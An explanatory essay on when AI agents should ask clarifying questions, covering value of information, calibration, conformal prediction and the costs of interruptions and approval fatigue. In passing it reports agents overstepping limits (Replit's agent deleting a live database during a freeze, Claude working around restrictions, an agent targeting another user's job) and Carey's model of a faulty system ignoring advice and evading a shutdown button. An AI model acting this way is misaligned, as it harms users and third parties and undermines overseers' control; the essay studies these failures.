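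Even then, they underestimated how much was missing, and their estimates got worse as the researchers hid more values. An agent that makes this mistake can get a useful answer and then wrongly conclude that nothing else is in doubt. Suppose the log-file instruction doesn't say which logs to delete or whether to delete the backup copies, and the agent's best guess about each is 90% likely to be right. If it notices only the first gap, it will ask which logs to delete and then go ahead. If a mistake about the backups would lose 200 minutes, going ahead has an expected loss of 20 minutes, which a second one-minute question would have prevented.

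### Noticing and guessing anyway

In the second pattern in HiL-Bench, the agent detected a lot of uncertainty but still made errors. More thinking time does not always help, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort in the REVOIR experiments. Huang and colleagues also found that models often stopped asking and answered before they had enough information to determine the answer.

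Guesses often turn out to be right, which can hide an agent's failure to ask. Huang and colleagues cite MediQ, a set of medical cases that begin with incomplete information. A model with 30 billion parameters answers 60–70% of them correctly without learning anything more, so a high score may reflect good guessing. To prevent this, MT-InfoSeek includes several versions of each problem, with the same initial information but different correct answers. A model that always picks the most likely answer will fail some of them.

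Guessing can be the right choice under Howard's rule. For a model that is right 65% of the time, perfect information is worth 35% of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. That may not justify delaying the user in a quiz, but it almost certainly would in a real diagnosis.

### Asking about the wrong thing

Models can struggle to identify which facts are missing even when they know how many they need. Huang and colleagues told some models how many values they needed and asked them to choose a smallest sufficient set. The models rarely picked exactly the right set when it contained two or more values. A similar pattern in HiL-Bench was an agent asking broad, imprecise questions without correcting its approach.

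A poor opening question often does little lasting harm. In MT-InfoSeek's logic problems, models that missed with their first question but found a needed value with their second got enough information nearly as often as models that started well. But the wasted question still takes up the principal's time, and may make them less willing to answer the next one.

HiL-Bench uses a score called Ask-F1 to penalise both wasted questions and missed blockers. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of the agent's questions that address a real blocker, and *recall*, the share of blockers that the agent asks about, so it is low if either is low. The table shows how this works for a task with four blockers, assuming each useful question addresses a different one.

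| Questions asked | Blockers addressed | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |

In this simplified case, the score is twice the number of blockers addressed, divided by the number of questions plus the number of blockers. Another question therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of addressing a new blocker is more than half the current score. For the agent that has asked five questions, the threshold is 33%.

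Under Howard's rule, a threshold of 33% is correct if missing a blocker is three times as bad as asking a question. Ask-F1 measures how well an agent finds blockers, but it applies the same threshold to every blocker, whether it concerns the label on a button or which database to erase.

HiL-Bench reports that training still helped a model with 32 billion parameters, which was rewarded through reinforcement learning for a version of Ask-F1. The model became better at seeking help and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over to kinds of task it had not trained on. The paper concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself, rather than learning tricks for one subject. Poor asking therefore seems to depend at least partly on what developers reward.

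A well-chosen question can also fail because the model uses the answer badly. In Twenty Questions, Huang and colleagues found that models whose questions were about equally informative could differ substantially in how often they identified the hidden object. Models also drew different conclusions from the same questions and answers. They narrowed down the broad category quickly but often struggled to tell the last few similar candidates apart. A question is worth less to a model with this weakness than the standard formula implies, because the formula assumes that the agent will draw the right conclusion from the reply.

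### When the instruction is already clear

Some harmful actions look like failures to ask but have a different cause. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to change nothing without permission. No reasonable reading of that instruction allowed the deletion, and a clarifying question would have produced the same answer, so uncertainty about his goal does not explain it.

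In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Goal uncertainty was probably not the main fault here either, because a restriction already indicates what the model must not do. A model might reasonably wonder whether someone had set a restriction by mistake, but that would be a reason to ask, and working around the restriction gave people no chance to answer.

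Howard's rule alone would not reliably prevent this, because an agent confident that its principal would approve of a workaround could calculate that asking wasn't worth the delay. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's current Model Spec instead flatly prohibits the model from getting around restrictions by delegating the action or carrying it out indirectly.

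## What if the agent's prior over goals is wrong?

An agent that follows Howard's rule uses its prior to choose an action, then uses the same prior to decide whether that choice needs checking. If the prior is overconfident, the agent makes more mistakes than it expects and also sees less reason to ask.

Suppose nobody has backed up the log files, so wrongly deleting by age loses 200 minutes, and asking a question takes one minute. An agent that is 99.8% sure the principal meant age values the answer at 0.4 minutes, so it deletes without asking. But if principals who give this instruction mean age only 95% of the time, deleting without asking loses an average of ten minutes, 25 times what the agent expected.

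Underconfidence does much less harm here. If the agent is 95% sure of the goal but is actually right 99.8% of the time, it asks every time and loses one minute per task, when acting would lose an average of 0.4. It wastes 0.6 minutes per task, compared with nine for overconfidence.

### Why the error can persist

An agent that asks too often can discover that its prior is wrong, because the answers almost always confirm its guess. If it asks too rarely, it may never find out, because a harmful deletion looks the same to it as a correct one. Someone may look for the missing records weeks later, when the agent has finished its work, and nobody may connect the loss with the instruction.

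Watching the principal is not always enough either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent cannot become certain of a person's goal from an action that would also be best under another goal, however reliably the person acts. For example, if the agent sees the principal delete a two-month-old log from the old server, both readings explain the deletion, but a question would distinguish between them.

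The one-step rule makes the problem worse because it leaves out what an answer reveals about later tasks. Suppose the agent expects the same instruction from 1,000 different principals, and sees a 2% chance that its guess is right for only 95% of them, not 99.8%. Its expected loss from acting on any one task is still only 0.6 minutes, so under the one-step rule it acts. But if the true frequency is 95%, asking about the first 60 tasks has a 95% chance of exposing at least one wrong guess. The agent could then ask about the other 940 and save an average of nine minutes on each. Given the 2% chance that the prior is wrong, this saves about 160 minutes on average, and the 60 questions take an hour. An agent therefore has a reason to test its prior only if it has some doubt about it.

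In this example, the agent's list includes the right goals but assigns them the wrong probabilities, so enough answers would correct them. Answers help less if the true goal is missing from the list, or if the agent has no good reason to choose any particular probabilities.

### When the true goal is missing

Suppose the principal meant the logs of a finished project, but the agent has considered only age and the old server. It has given the true goal a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes's theorem.

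REVOIR partly avoids this, because the language model can propose new intents after each reply. But the agent has to decide whether to ask before it hears the reply, and an intent not yet on the list adds nothing to the question's calculated value. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have a trustworthy model of the prior.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes a test of whether language models can fill such gaps. In one example, a person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot holding block 2. The robot knows only the first goal. The researchers gave each model the person's plan and the robot's incomplete list of goals, and counted an answer as correct only if it named every goal and no others. The models' success varied.

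Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how an error in an agent's model of its goals can stop it from deferring to a person. In Carey's game, an AI system chooses between a safe action, which gains 1, and a bold one, which is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50. Only the person knows which would happen. A correctly programmed system follows the person's advice because the advice tells it which outcome to expect.

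In one case in ten, however, a sign error makes the system score the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty system expects the bold action to gain either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person advises. Carey then gives the person a shutdown button, but the faulty system ignores it because it scores shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. The person's instructions have no value to this system because none could change which action it scores highest. The loss of 50 occurs in only 5% of games, but it lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2 in any game, so they would do better without the system.

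A similar bug could affect the agent's decision about the log files. If the software counted the hour spent restoring records as an hour saved, deleting by age would look best under both readings, and the agent would calculate that asking was worth nothing.

Carey notes that, with a small change to the example, a wrong prior causes the same failure. In either case, the system's beliefs do not converge on the truth, no matter how many instructions it receives. The earlier proofs that an uncertain agent will defer don't cover these cases, because they assume that its posterior is correct. The objection about fully updated deference also depends on the posterior being wrong.

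Carey also tested several repairs:

- **Forcing the system to obey the button.** The person can advise the safe action and press the button if the system takes the bold one. The average payoff is then 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a route that avoids the button, it takes that route.
- **Rewarding the system for shutting down.** A large reward makes even a correctly programmed system shut itself down, so the person gains nothing.
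- **Compensating the system exactly for what it expects to lose by shutting down.** This works if avoiding the button has a slight disadvantage for the system, and fails if it has a slight advantage.

Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which a robot obeys at first and checks whether its model explains the orders, but this check can also miss an error. Carey describes a system that mistakes two different actions for one. For example, an agent's software might record both archiving a file and deleting it as "clear". If the principal always archives and the agent correctly predicts "clear" every time, the agent can pass the check and then start deleting files.

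Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove or bypass it. The module would work even if the agent's prior were wrong.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about the goal it received. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. The engineer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the engineer forgets to penalise it. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive straight into any lava it later encounters.

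In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the engineer chose a function that worked well on the training maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward that the written one earns in training)

The number β measures how good the robot believes the engineer is at writing reward functions. Training had no lava, so the written function would have worked equally well there whether the engineer hated lava, liked it or didn't care. The robot therefore remains uncertain about the engineer's preference.

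The same reasoning applies to log files. Suppose the principal wrote the rule "delete logs over thirty days old" when the folder held only debugging output, and the company later moved its audit records there. Before the move, the rule worked equally well whether or not the principal valued audit records, so it is not evidence that the agent may delete them.

A robot that is uncertain about its reward function can still be careless if it maximises expected reward, because it only averages over the possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample possible reward functions and choose the route with the best worst-case score. On test maps where 5% of squares were lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward function literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. It did less well when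 the squares were first labelled by a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets.

Under the worst-case rule, the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops such questions, but its method still needs a prior over the possible true reward functions.

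Inverse reward design lengthens the list of possible goals but doesn't guarantee that it is complete. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect the method to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. For example, if an agent describes files only by age and size, no combination of the two can express "keep the audit records".

### When no single prior is defensible

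An agent that has just started working for a company may have no grounds for choosing between a prior of 90% and one of 99.8%. It can instead keep a *set of priors*, such as every probability in that range. When different priors favor different actions, the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. One such rule is *maximin*, under which the agent chooses the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

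With 200 minutes at stake, deleting by age has an expected loss of between 0.4 and 20 minutes, depending on the prior. Deleting only the old server's logs has an expected loss of between 9 and 10 minutes, and asking always loses one minute, so a maximin agent asks. The maximin rule protects the agent against overconfidence but makes it ask a lot of questions. It acts without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.5% under every prior in the set.

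This calculation assumes that the principal's answer is reliable. If the answer is less reliable, a maximin agent may prefer not to hear it. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that a decision-maker with a set of priors can be willing to give something up to avoid free information.

Under the original figures, a wrong deletion loses an hour and the agent is exactly 90% sure that the principal meant age. A colleague the agent has never dealt with offers an opinion, and the agent assumes only that the colleague is right between 20% and 80% of the time. The table shows the worst-case expected utility of each action, in minutes.

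| What the colleague says | Probability that the principal meant age | Delete by age | Delete only the old server's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 3 | 1 |
| "By age" | 69% to 97% | −11.5 | 0.3 |
| "The old server" | 69% to 97% | −11.5 | 0.3 |

Either reply turns a precise probability into a wide range, an effect called *dilation*. The reply "by age" makes that reading more likely if the colleague is usually right and less likely if the colleague is usually wrong. After either reply, the maximin agent deletes only the old server's logs.

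The agent can predict this before it hears the colleague's reply. It knows that deleting only the old server's logs is worth one minute on average, and that deleting by age without hearing the reply is worth three. It would therefore give up to two minutes to avoid hearing the reply.

The usual proof that free information does no harm fails here because the maximin agent won't delete by age after hearing the colleague, even though it still could. The colleague's reply would be harmless if the agent could commit in advance to ignoring it. Grünwald and Halpern show in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that such a decision-maker can do better by ignoring information, even when the information is relevant to the prediction.

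An agent with a single prior can have a similar problem if it doesn't trust itself to update correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that rationality can require such an agent to reject free, relevant information. This could apply to a language model that estimates its probabilities from scratch after each reply.

### How well calibrated are language models?

Whether a wrong prior is a serious problem in practice depends on how inaccurate language models' stated probabilities are. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that standard training, which consists of learning to predict text and learning from people's preferences between answers, does not force a model's stated probabilities to match how often it is right.

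*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether five models could tell that a request was incomplete. Half of the shopping requests lacked details such as colour, and half of the household requests lacked either the object to move or its destination. At each step, the agent rated the request from 0 (complete) to 1 (critical details missing), with instructions to ask if the rating was 0.5 or higher. The table shows how many of the incomplete requests each model asked about, and how many of the requests it asked about were incomplete.

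| Model | Shopping: incomplete requests it asked about | Shopping: requests it asked about that were incomplete | Household: incomplete requests it asked about | Household: requests it asked about that were incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
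| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 25% | 73% | 71% |

An agent that asked at random would score about 50% in the second and fourth percentage columns. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 did much worse, asking nearly three times as often about complete requests as about incomplete ones. Lowering its threshold to 0.25 barely helped, so the main problem was the ratings rather than the threshold.

These ratings are not probabilities over goals, so an agent could not use them directly in Howard's formula. Matsnev also compared GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions with how often it completed the task. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the benchmark and prompt.

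*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found that all three coding agents in its study overestimated their chances of success. They succeeded at between 22% and 35% of their tasks. On one task, an agent estimated a 72% probability of success before any code existed, and a second agent that checked the work partway through estimated 78%.

Models also seem to be biased towards their own suggestions, which matters when an agent writes the list of possible goals itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of four answers, only one of which could be right, so the four numbers should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared to come from a user. Rescaling such numbers to total 100%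 does not make them accurate.

Calibration varies a lot between models. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Gemma gave its preferred option an average probability of 93.6% but was right only 72.8% of the time. Jev, a model designed to return probabilities over a list of options, and Qwen, a general-purpose model, each had less than half of Gemma's calibration error. If an agent deciding about easily restored log files had the same gap as Gemma, it would expect to lose 0.6 minutes by acting, so it would act. It would actually lose 2.7 minutes on average, so it should have spent a minute asking.

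### Recalibration

A developer who has examples with known answers can use them to correct a model's probabilities. A common method is *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen to fit the examples. With two possible readings, dividing by 2.1 turns 99.8% into 95%, low enough that the log-file agent would ask.

In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the method reduced the calibration error of classifiers fine-tuned to identify emotions in text from about 0.13 to 0.05 on data like their training data, and from about 0.2 to 0.06 on other data. Predictions of a user's intentions may be harder to calibrate.

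The examples must record what individual principals meant. If six reviewers out of ten think "old" refers to age, a developer who labels the example by majority vote teaches the agent to be nearly certain of that reading. But the next principal may belong to the minority, so the right confidence is 60%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) accordingly measures calibration by comparing the model's confidence with a label drawn from a single person.

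Recalibration makes stated probabilities match observed frequencies on average, provided that new tasks resemble the examples, but this average can hide a serious error. Suppose an agent reports 99.8% confidence on many kinds of task and is right 99.8% of the time. If one in 25 of those tasks is a log deletion, the agent could be wrong about 5% of the log deletions and right about everything else. It would be perfectly calibrated overall and still lose an average of ten minutes per log deletion. Temperature scaling also cannot add a missing goal or change which goal the model ranks as most likely.

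### Random audit questions

An agent can get the evidence it lacks by asking about a random sample of the tasks on which it would otherwise have acted. If the principals answer truthfully, the share of wrong guesses is an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate on those tasks, whatever its prior. Asking can also reveal a goal missing from its prior, as long as the principals can reject all the options offered.

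An overconfident agent would calculate that each audit question is a waste of time and choose not to ask it, so the developer has to require the questions in advance.

Audits work best if they are frequent at first. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, it needs an average of 20 audit questions to find its first mistake. An agent that audited one task in 20 would take 400 tasks to ask that many questions, and would lose about 3,800 minutes on the 380 tasks it didn't ask about. An agent that asked about every task would find its first mistake after about 20 minutes of questions.

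It takes much longer to show that an agent can safely stop asking. If a mistake wastes 200 minutes, the error rate must be below 0.5%. To be 95% confident of that, a developer would need about 600 audit answers with no wrong guesses, and the error rate would have to stay the same afterwards.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives a guarantee without requiring the model's probabilities to be accurate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

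1. A language model lists four possible actions, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
3. The researchers collect about 400 example tasks with known correct options and record the score that the model gave each correct option.
4. They set a cut-off low enough that the correct option passes it in the desired share of tasks, such as 85%, with a small correction for the limited number of examples.
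5. On a new task, the robot keeps every option that passes the cut-off. If only one remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks the person to choose.

If new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples, the robot will keep the correct option among its choices at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues extended this guarantee to plans with several steps by calibrating on whole sequences of actions. The guarantee still holds with a less accurate model, but the robot asks for help more often. With a target of 85%, a kitchen robot using Google's PaLM 2 asked for help in 67% of tasks, while one using the older GPT-3.5 would have asked in 86%.

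The guarantee also holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed 76% of the tasks, below the target.

The "not listed" option lets the robot handle a missing goal, because the person can then supply the right action. The log-file agent could use the same idea. If a wrong deletion loses 200 minutes, the agent should ask whenever it sees more than a 0.5% chance that the right interpretation is missing from its list. Conformal prediction uses examples to set the cut-off for this option, so the agent doesn't have to guess how often its list is incomplete.

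The guarantee limits how often the robot makes mistakes, regardless of how serious they are. A robot could reach 85% by getting every harmless task right and most of the dangerous ones wrong. This matters most when a mistake cannot be undone. Howard's rule would allow a 10% error rate for log files that are easy to restore and only 0.5% for files with no backup, so the developer would need a separate target and separate examples for each level of risk.

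Strict targets also need more data. Ren and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that their particular set of examples had produced a valid cut-off. At that confidence, 400 examples can guarantee a success rate of at most about 98.9%, unless the robot always asks. Guaranteeing 99.5% would take about 920 examples.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a chatbot that can ask several questions in a row. A language model scores how ambiguous the request still is, and the chatbot keeps asking until the score passes a calibrated cut-off. The developer sets the minimum probability that the request is unambiguous by the time the chatbot answers, and a higher minimum leads to more questions. The chatbot may still answer an unambiguous request wrongly, and it may ask about ambiguities that don't affect the answer.

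## What does a question cost, and who pays?

In the log-file examples so far, the principal has spent one minute reading each question and typing a reply. That minute is only part of the query cost. The table lists all the parts and how far each can be expressed in minutes.

| Part of the query cost | How to express it in minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading and answering | Time it |
| Interrupting other work | Time the other work; stress needs a rating or a price |
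| Waiting for the reply | Multiply the wait by the value lost per minute |
| Disclosing private information | No direct measure; ask what the principal would give up to avoid it |
| Less attention to later questions | Count the mistakes the principal misses later |

A question can hold up an agent for far longer than the user takes to answer it. A user quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started a coding agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. If it had stopped at 10:05 to ask something, the answer might have taken a minute, but the agent would have spent the night waiting for it.

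Disclosure is the hardest part to quantify. To explain which logs an agent must keep, for example, a principal might have to reveal that the company expects a lawsuit.

### What interruptions do to people

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people play a human resources manager and each answer three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes by phone or instant message. The supervisor asked about personnel in one batch and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The times below exclude time spent on the interruptions.

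| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People who were interrupted worked faster and made no more errors, but felt worse. Mark and colleagues suggest that people sped up and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose. People who weren't interrupted took 22.8 minutes to finish a whole batch. The popular claim that refocusing after an interruption takes 23 minutes does not come from this experiment.

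*If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) found a similar split between time and feelings. Sixteen people edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web. In most trials, a full-screen window covered their work and they had to choose a headline for a news story. The window appeared at a moment the researchers had predicted would be good for an interruption (such as just after an edit), at one they had predicted would be bad (such as in the middle of an edit), or at random.

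Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones. The timing had no significant effect on how long the task took or how quickly people returned to it, although the software recorded times only to the second.

An agent that counted only lost working time would therefore put the cost of interruptions at zero or, based on the email experiment, conclude that they save time. Most people would presumably pay something to avoid the extra stress, so the true cost is higher. Neither experiment shows how much higher, or what happens over months of interruptions.

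### Pointless questions are more tiring

The interruptions in those experiments did nothing to help people with their work, whereas a good question from an agent does. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, built a measure of *user-attention cost* that takes this into account. Each question has a cost of

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how useful the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model supplies both scores. A clear, useful question with r = 18 and v = 9 costs 1.2 units. An equally clear question that the user has already answered, with v = 1, costs 2.

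To check the measure, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. In 60 pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher calculated cost more tiring 75% of the time. Usefulness scores alone predicted their choice almost as well, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions predicted it little better than chance, at 57%.

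The annotators' judgments suggest that a pointless question is more of a burden than a useful one of the same length. If so, an extra penalty for useless questions isn't double counting, even though Howard's rule already excludes them because their answers have no value. But the annotators were reading finished conversations and weren't interrupted by the questions they judged.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how highly users would have to value their attention to prefer fewer questions. They ran eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with and without a limit of three questions. On a 100-point scale of task reward, the questions beyond the limit added about 1.8 points per unit of attention cost. If a perfect result saves the principal an hour, 1.8 points are worth about 65 seconds. A principal who would give up more than 65 seconds to avoid one unit of attention cost is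 better off with the limit.

Without a limit, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than 7 points (over four minutes) per unit of attention, while no other model gained more than 3.3. A principal who values a unit of attention at three minutes should therefore let those two models ask more than the others.

### Weighing an interruption against a delay

An agent can avoid interrupting its principal by leaving the question until they are free, but then it has to wait. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out this trade-off for alerts about new email. Their model used the user's calendar, the sounds in the office and activity at the computer to estimate what the user was probably doing. The expected cost of an alert is then

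Σ p(F) C(F), summed over states of attention F,

where C(F) is the cost of interrupting someone in that state, such as a meeting or light browsing. A text classifier estimated how urgent each message was, which gave an expected loss per minute of delay. Since users eventually check their email anyway, an alert saves only the loss between now and then. The system should send it if that saving exceeds the expected cost of the interruption.

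An agent with a question can interrupt the principal, wait until they next look at their messages, or act on its best guess. Suppose an interruption loses five minutes if the principal is concentrating, which has a 60% chance, and one minute otherwise. The expected loss from interrupting is then 3.4 minutes. The principal will next look at their messages in half an hour, and each minute of delay loses 0.1 minutes of value, so waiting loses three minutes. Answering takes one minute either way. The agent is 95% sure that the principal meant "delete by age".

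| What the agent does | Expected loss if a backup exists | Expected loss with no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Asks now | 4.4 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Leaves the question for half an hour | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Acts on its best guess | 3.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

If the agent counts only the minute a question takes, it should ask whether or not there is a backup. If it also counts interruption and delay, it should act when there is a backup, even though a mistake would take an hour to repair. When there is no backup, it should leave the question for the principal to find.

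Horvitz and colleagues also considered combining several messages into one alert. If two such questions are waiting, asking both now saves six minutes of delay, so asking now becomes better than waiting if the joint interruption takes four minutes. They warn that adding up the values of separate messages can overestimate the benefit, because messages that arrive together often concern the same thing.

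### Fixed charges and word budgets

Recent experiments with language-model agents use simpler cost models. Dong and colleagues used a fixed cost, which is the same whether the agent interrupts a meeting or a coffee break.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user configure a cost function that covers the effort of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong action. For their question-answering test, they used a word budget, which penalizes only messages over a certain length, such as 100 words from the agent or 50 from the user. An agent could therefore interrupt ten times without penalty if each question and answer were short. This fits poorly with the annotators' judgments, in which length hardly mattered.

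Neither these models nor Zhang and colleagues' measure includes disclosure or raises the cost of a question when others came before it. Suppose an agent is reorganising a company's log storage and finds five points unclear. The points concern separate decisions, so the values of the answers can be added together. The first question costs two minutes, and each later one costs 1.5 minutes more than the one before, because the principal is losing patience.

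| Question | Value of the answer | Cost if fixed | Cost if rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

If each question has the same cost, the agent should ask all five. If the cost rises with each question, it should stop after three, for a net gain of 15.5 minutes. An agent that wrongly assumed a constant cost would ask all five and gain only eight minutes.

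The order of the questions also matters. If the least valuable one comes up first, an agent following the one-step rule asks it, since three minutes is more than two. But this adds 1.5 minutes to every later question, so the one worth six minutes is no longer worth asking. The net gain falls to 12.5 minutes, which means that asking the first question loses three minutes overall instead of gaining one. An agent that expects to need the principal's attention later should therefore require a question to be more valuable before asking it now.

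### When approval becomes automatic

The clearest evidence that questions affect later ones comes from permission requests, which are a form of deferring. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In early 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

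Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the requests. Even so, so large a drop within a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

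Approving a request almost automatically takes less time than reading it carefully, but it can reduce the value of the request by more than the time saved. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for a command that would lose 200 minutes, so the average loss without any check is 12 seconds per request. A careful user who spends ten seconds on each request and catches every dangerous command saves two seconds per request on average. A user who clicks within two seconds and catches 17% of the dangerous commands prevents about two seconds of loss, and so breaks even. If that user catches only 5%, they prevent 0.6 seconds of loss and are 1.4 seconds worse off than with no check. A user who approves everything gives the agent no information.

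Asking less often can restore the value of asking. If the agent requested approval for only one command in 20 and still included every dangerous one, each ten-second careful reading would prevent an average loss of four minutes. People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual commands, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

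By June 2026, 62% of users had already reduced the number of requests by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in the same research, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from answering requests to watching the work, which also takes attention but lets them choose when to give it.

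Anthropic's alternative, *auto mode*, has a classifier check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

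### Who pays for the mistake

Answering a question takes the user's time and attention, but if the agent acts without asking and gets it wrong, the mistake may harm someone else. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete it, though it could have been another person's.

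Suppose a colleague relies on the log files. A question takes one minute of the user's time. If the agent wrongly deletes files by age, the user loses ten minutes and the colleague loses 190. The agent's developer loses the equivalent of 0.2 minutes per question, because some irritated users leave, and four minutes per error, in handling complaints. The last column of the table applies the earlier threshold, 1 − c/A, to these losses.

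| Whose losses count | Loss from asking | Loss from the mistake | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Developer | 0.2 | 4 | 95% |
| User and colleague | 1 | 200 | 99.5% |
| All three | 1.2 | 204 | 99.4% |

An agent that is 97% sure should act if it considers only the user or only the developer, but it should ask if it also considers the colleague. Adding the developer's losses to everyone else's makes little difference here.

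Making the developer liable could lead the agent to ask too often. If the developer had to compensate the colleague in full, its loss from a mistake would rise to 194 minutes and its preferred threshold to 99.9%. That threshold is too high because the developer would bear nearly all of the loss from a mistake but only a sixth of the loss from a question.

These totals give a minute of the colleague's time the same weight as a minute of the user's. Howard's theory describes one decision-maker with one set of utilities, so it can't be used to decide whether that weighting is right. An employer can protect colleagues from a user who ignores their losses. For example, Claude Code lets organisations specify actions that auto mode always blocks, even when a user has asked for them.

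### Learning the cost without endless questions

The cost of an interruption varies with the person and the moment, so an agent may have reason to ask how busy its principal is. That question is also an interruption, so the agent has to estimate its cost before asking it, and may have reason to ask about that cost too.

*Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) deals with this regress in BusyBody, a program that asked office workers whether they were busy and learned to predict the answer. Some versions calculated how much each question would be worth to the program's later predictions and asked only if that exceeded the question's cost. Kapoor and Horvitz ended the regress by setting the cost themselves, at $2 if the person was busy and $1 if not.

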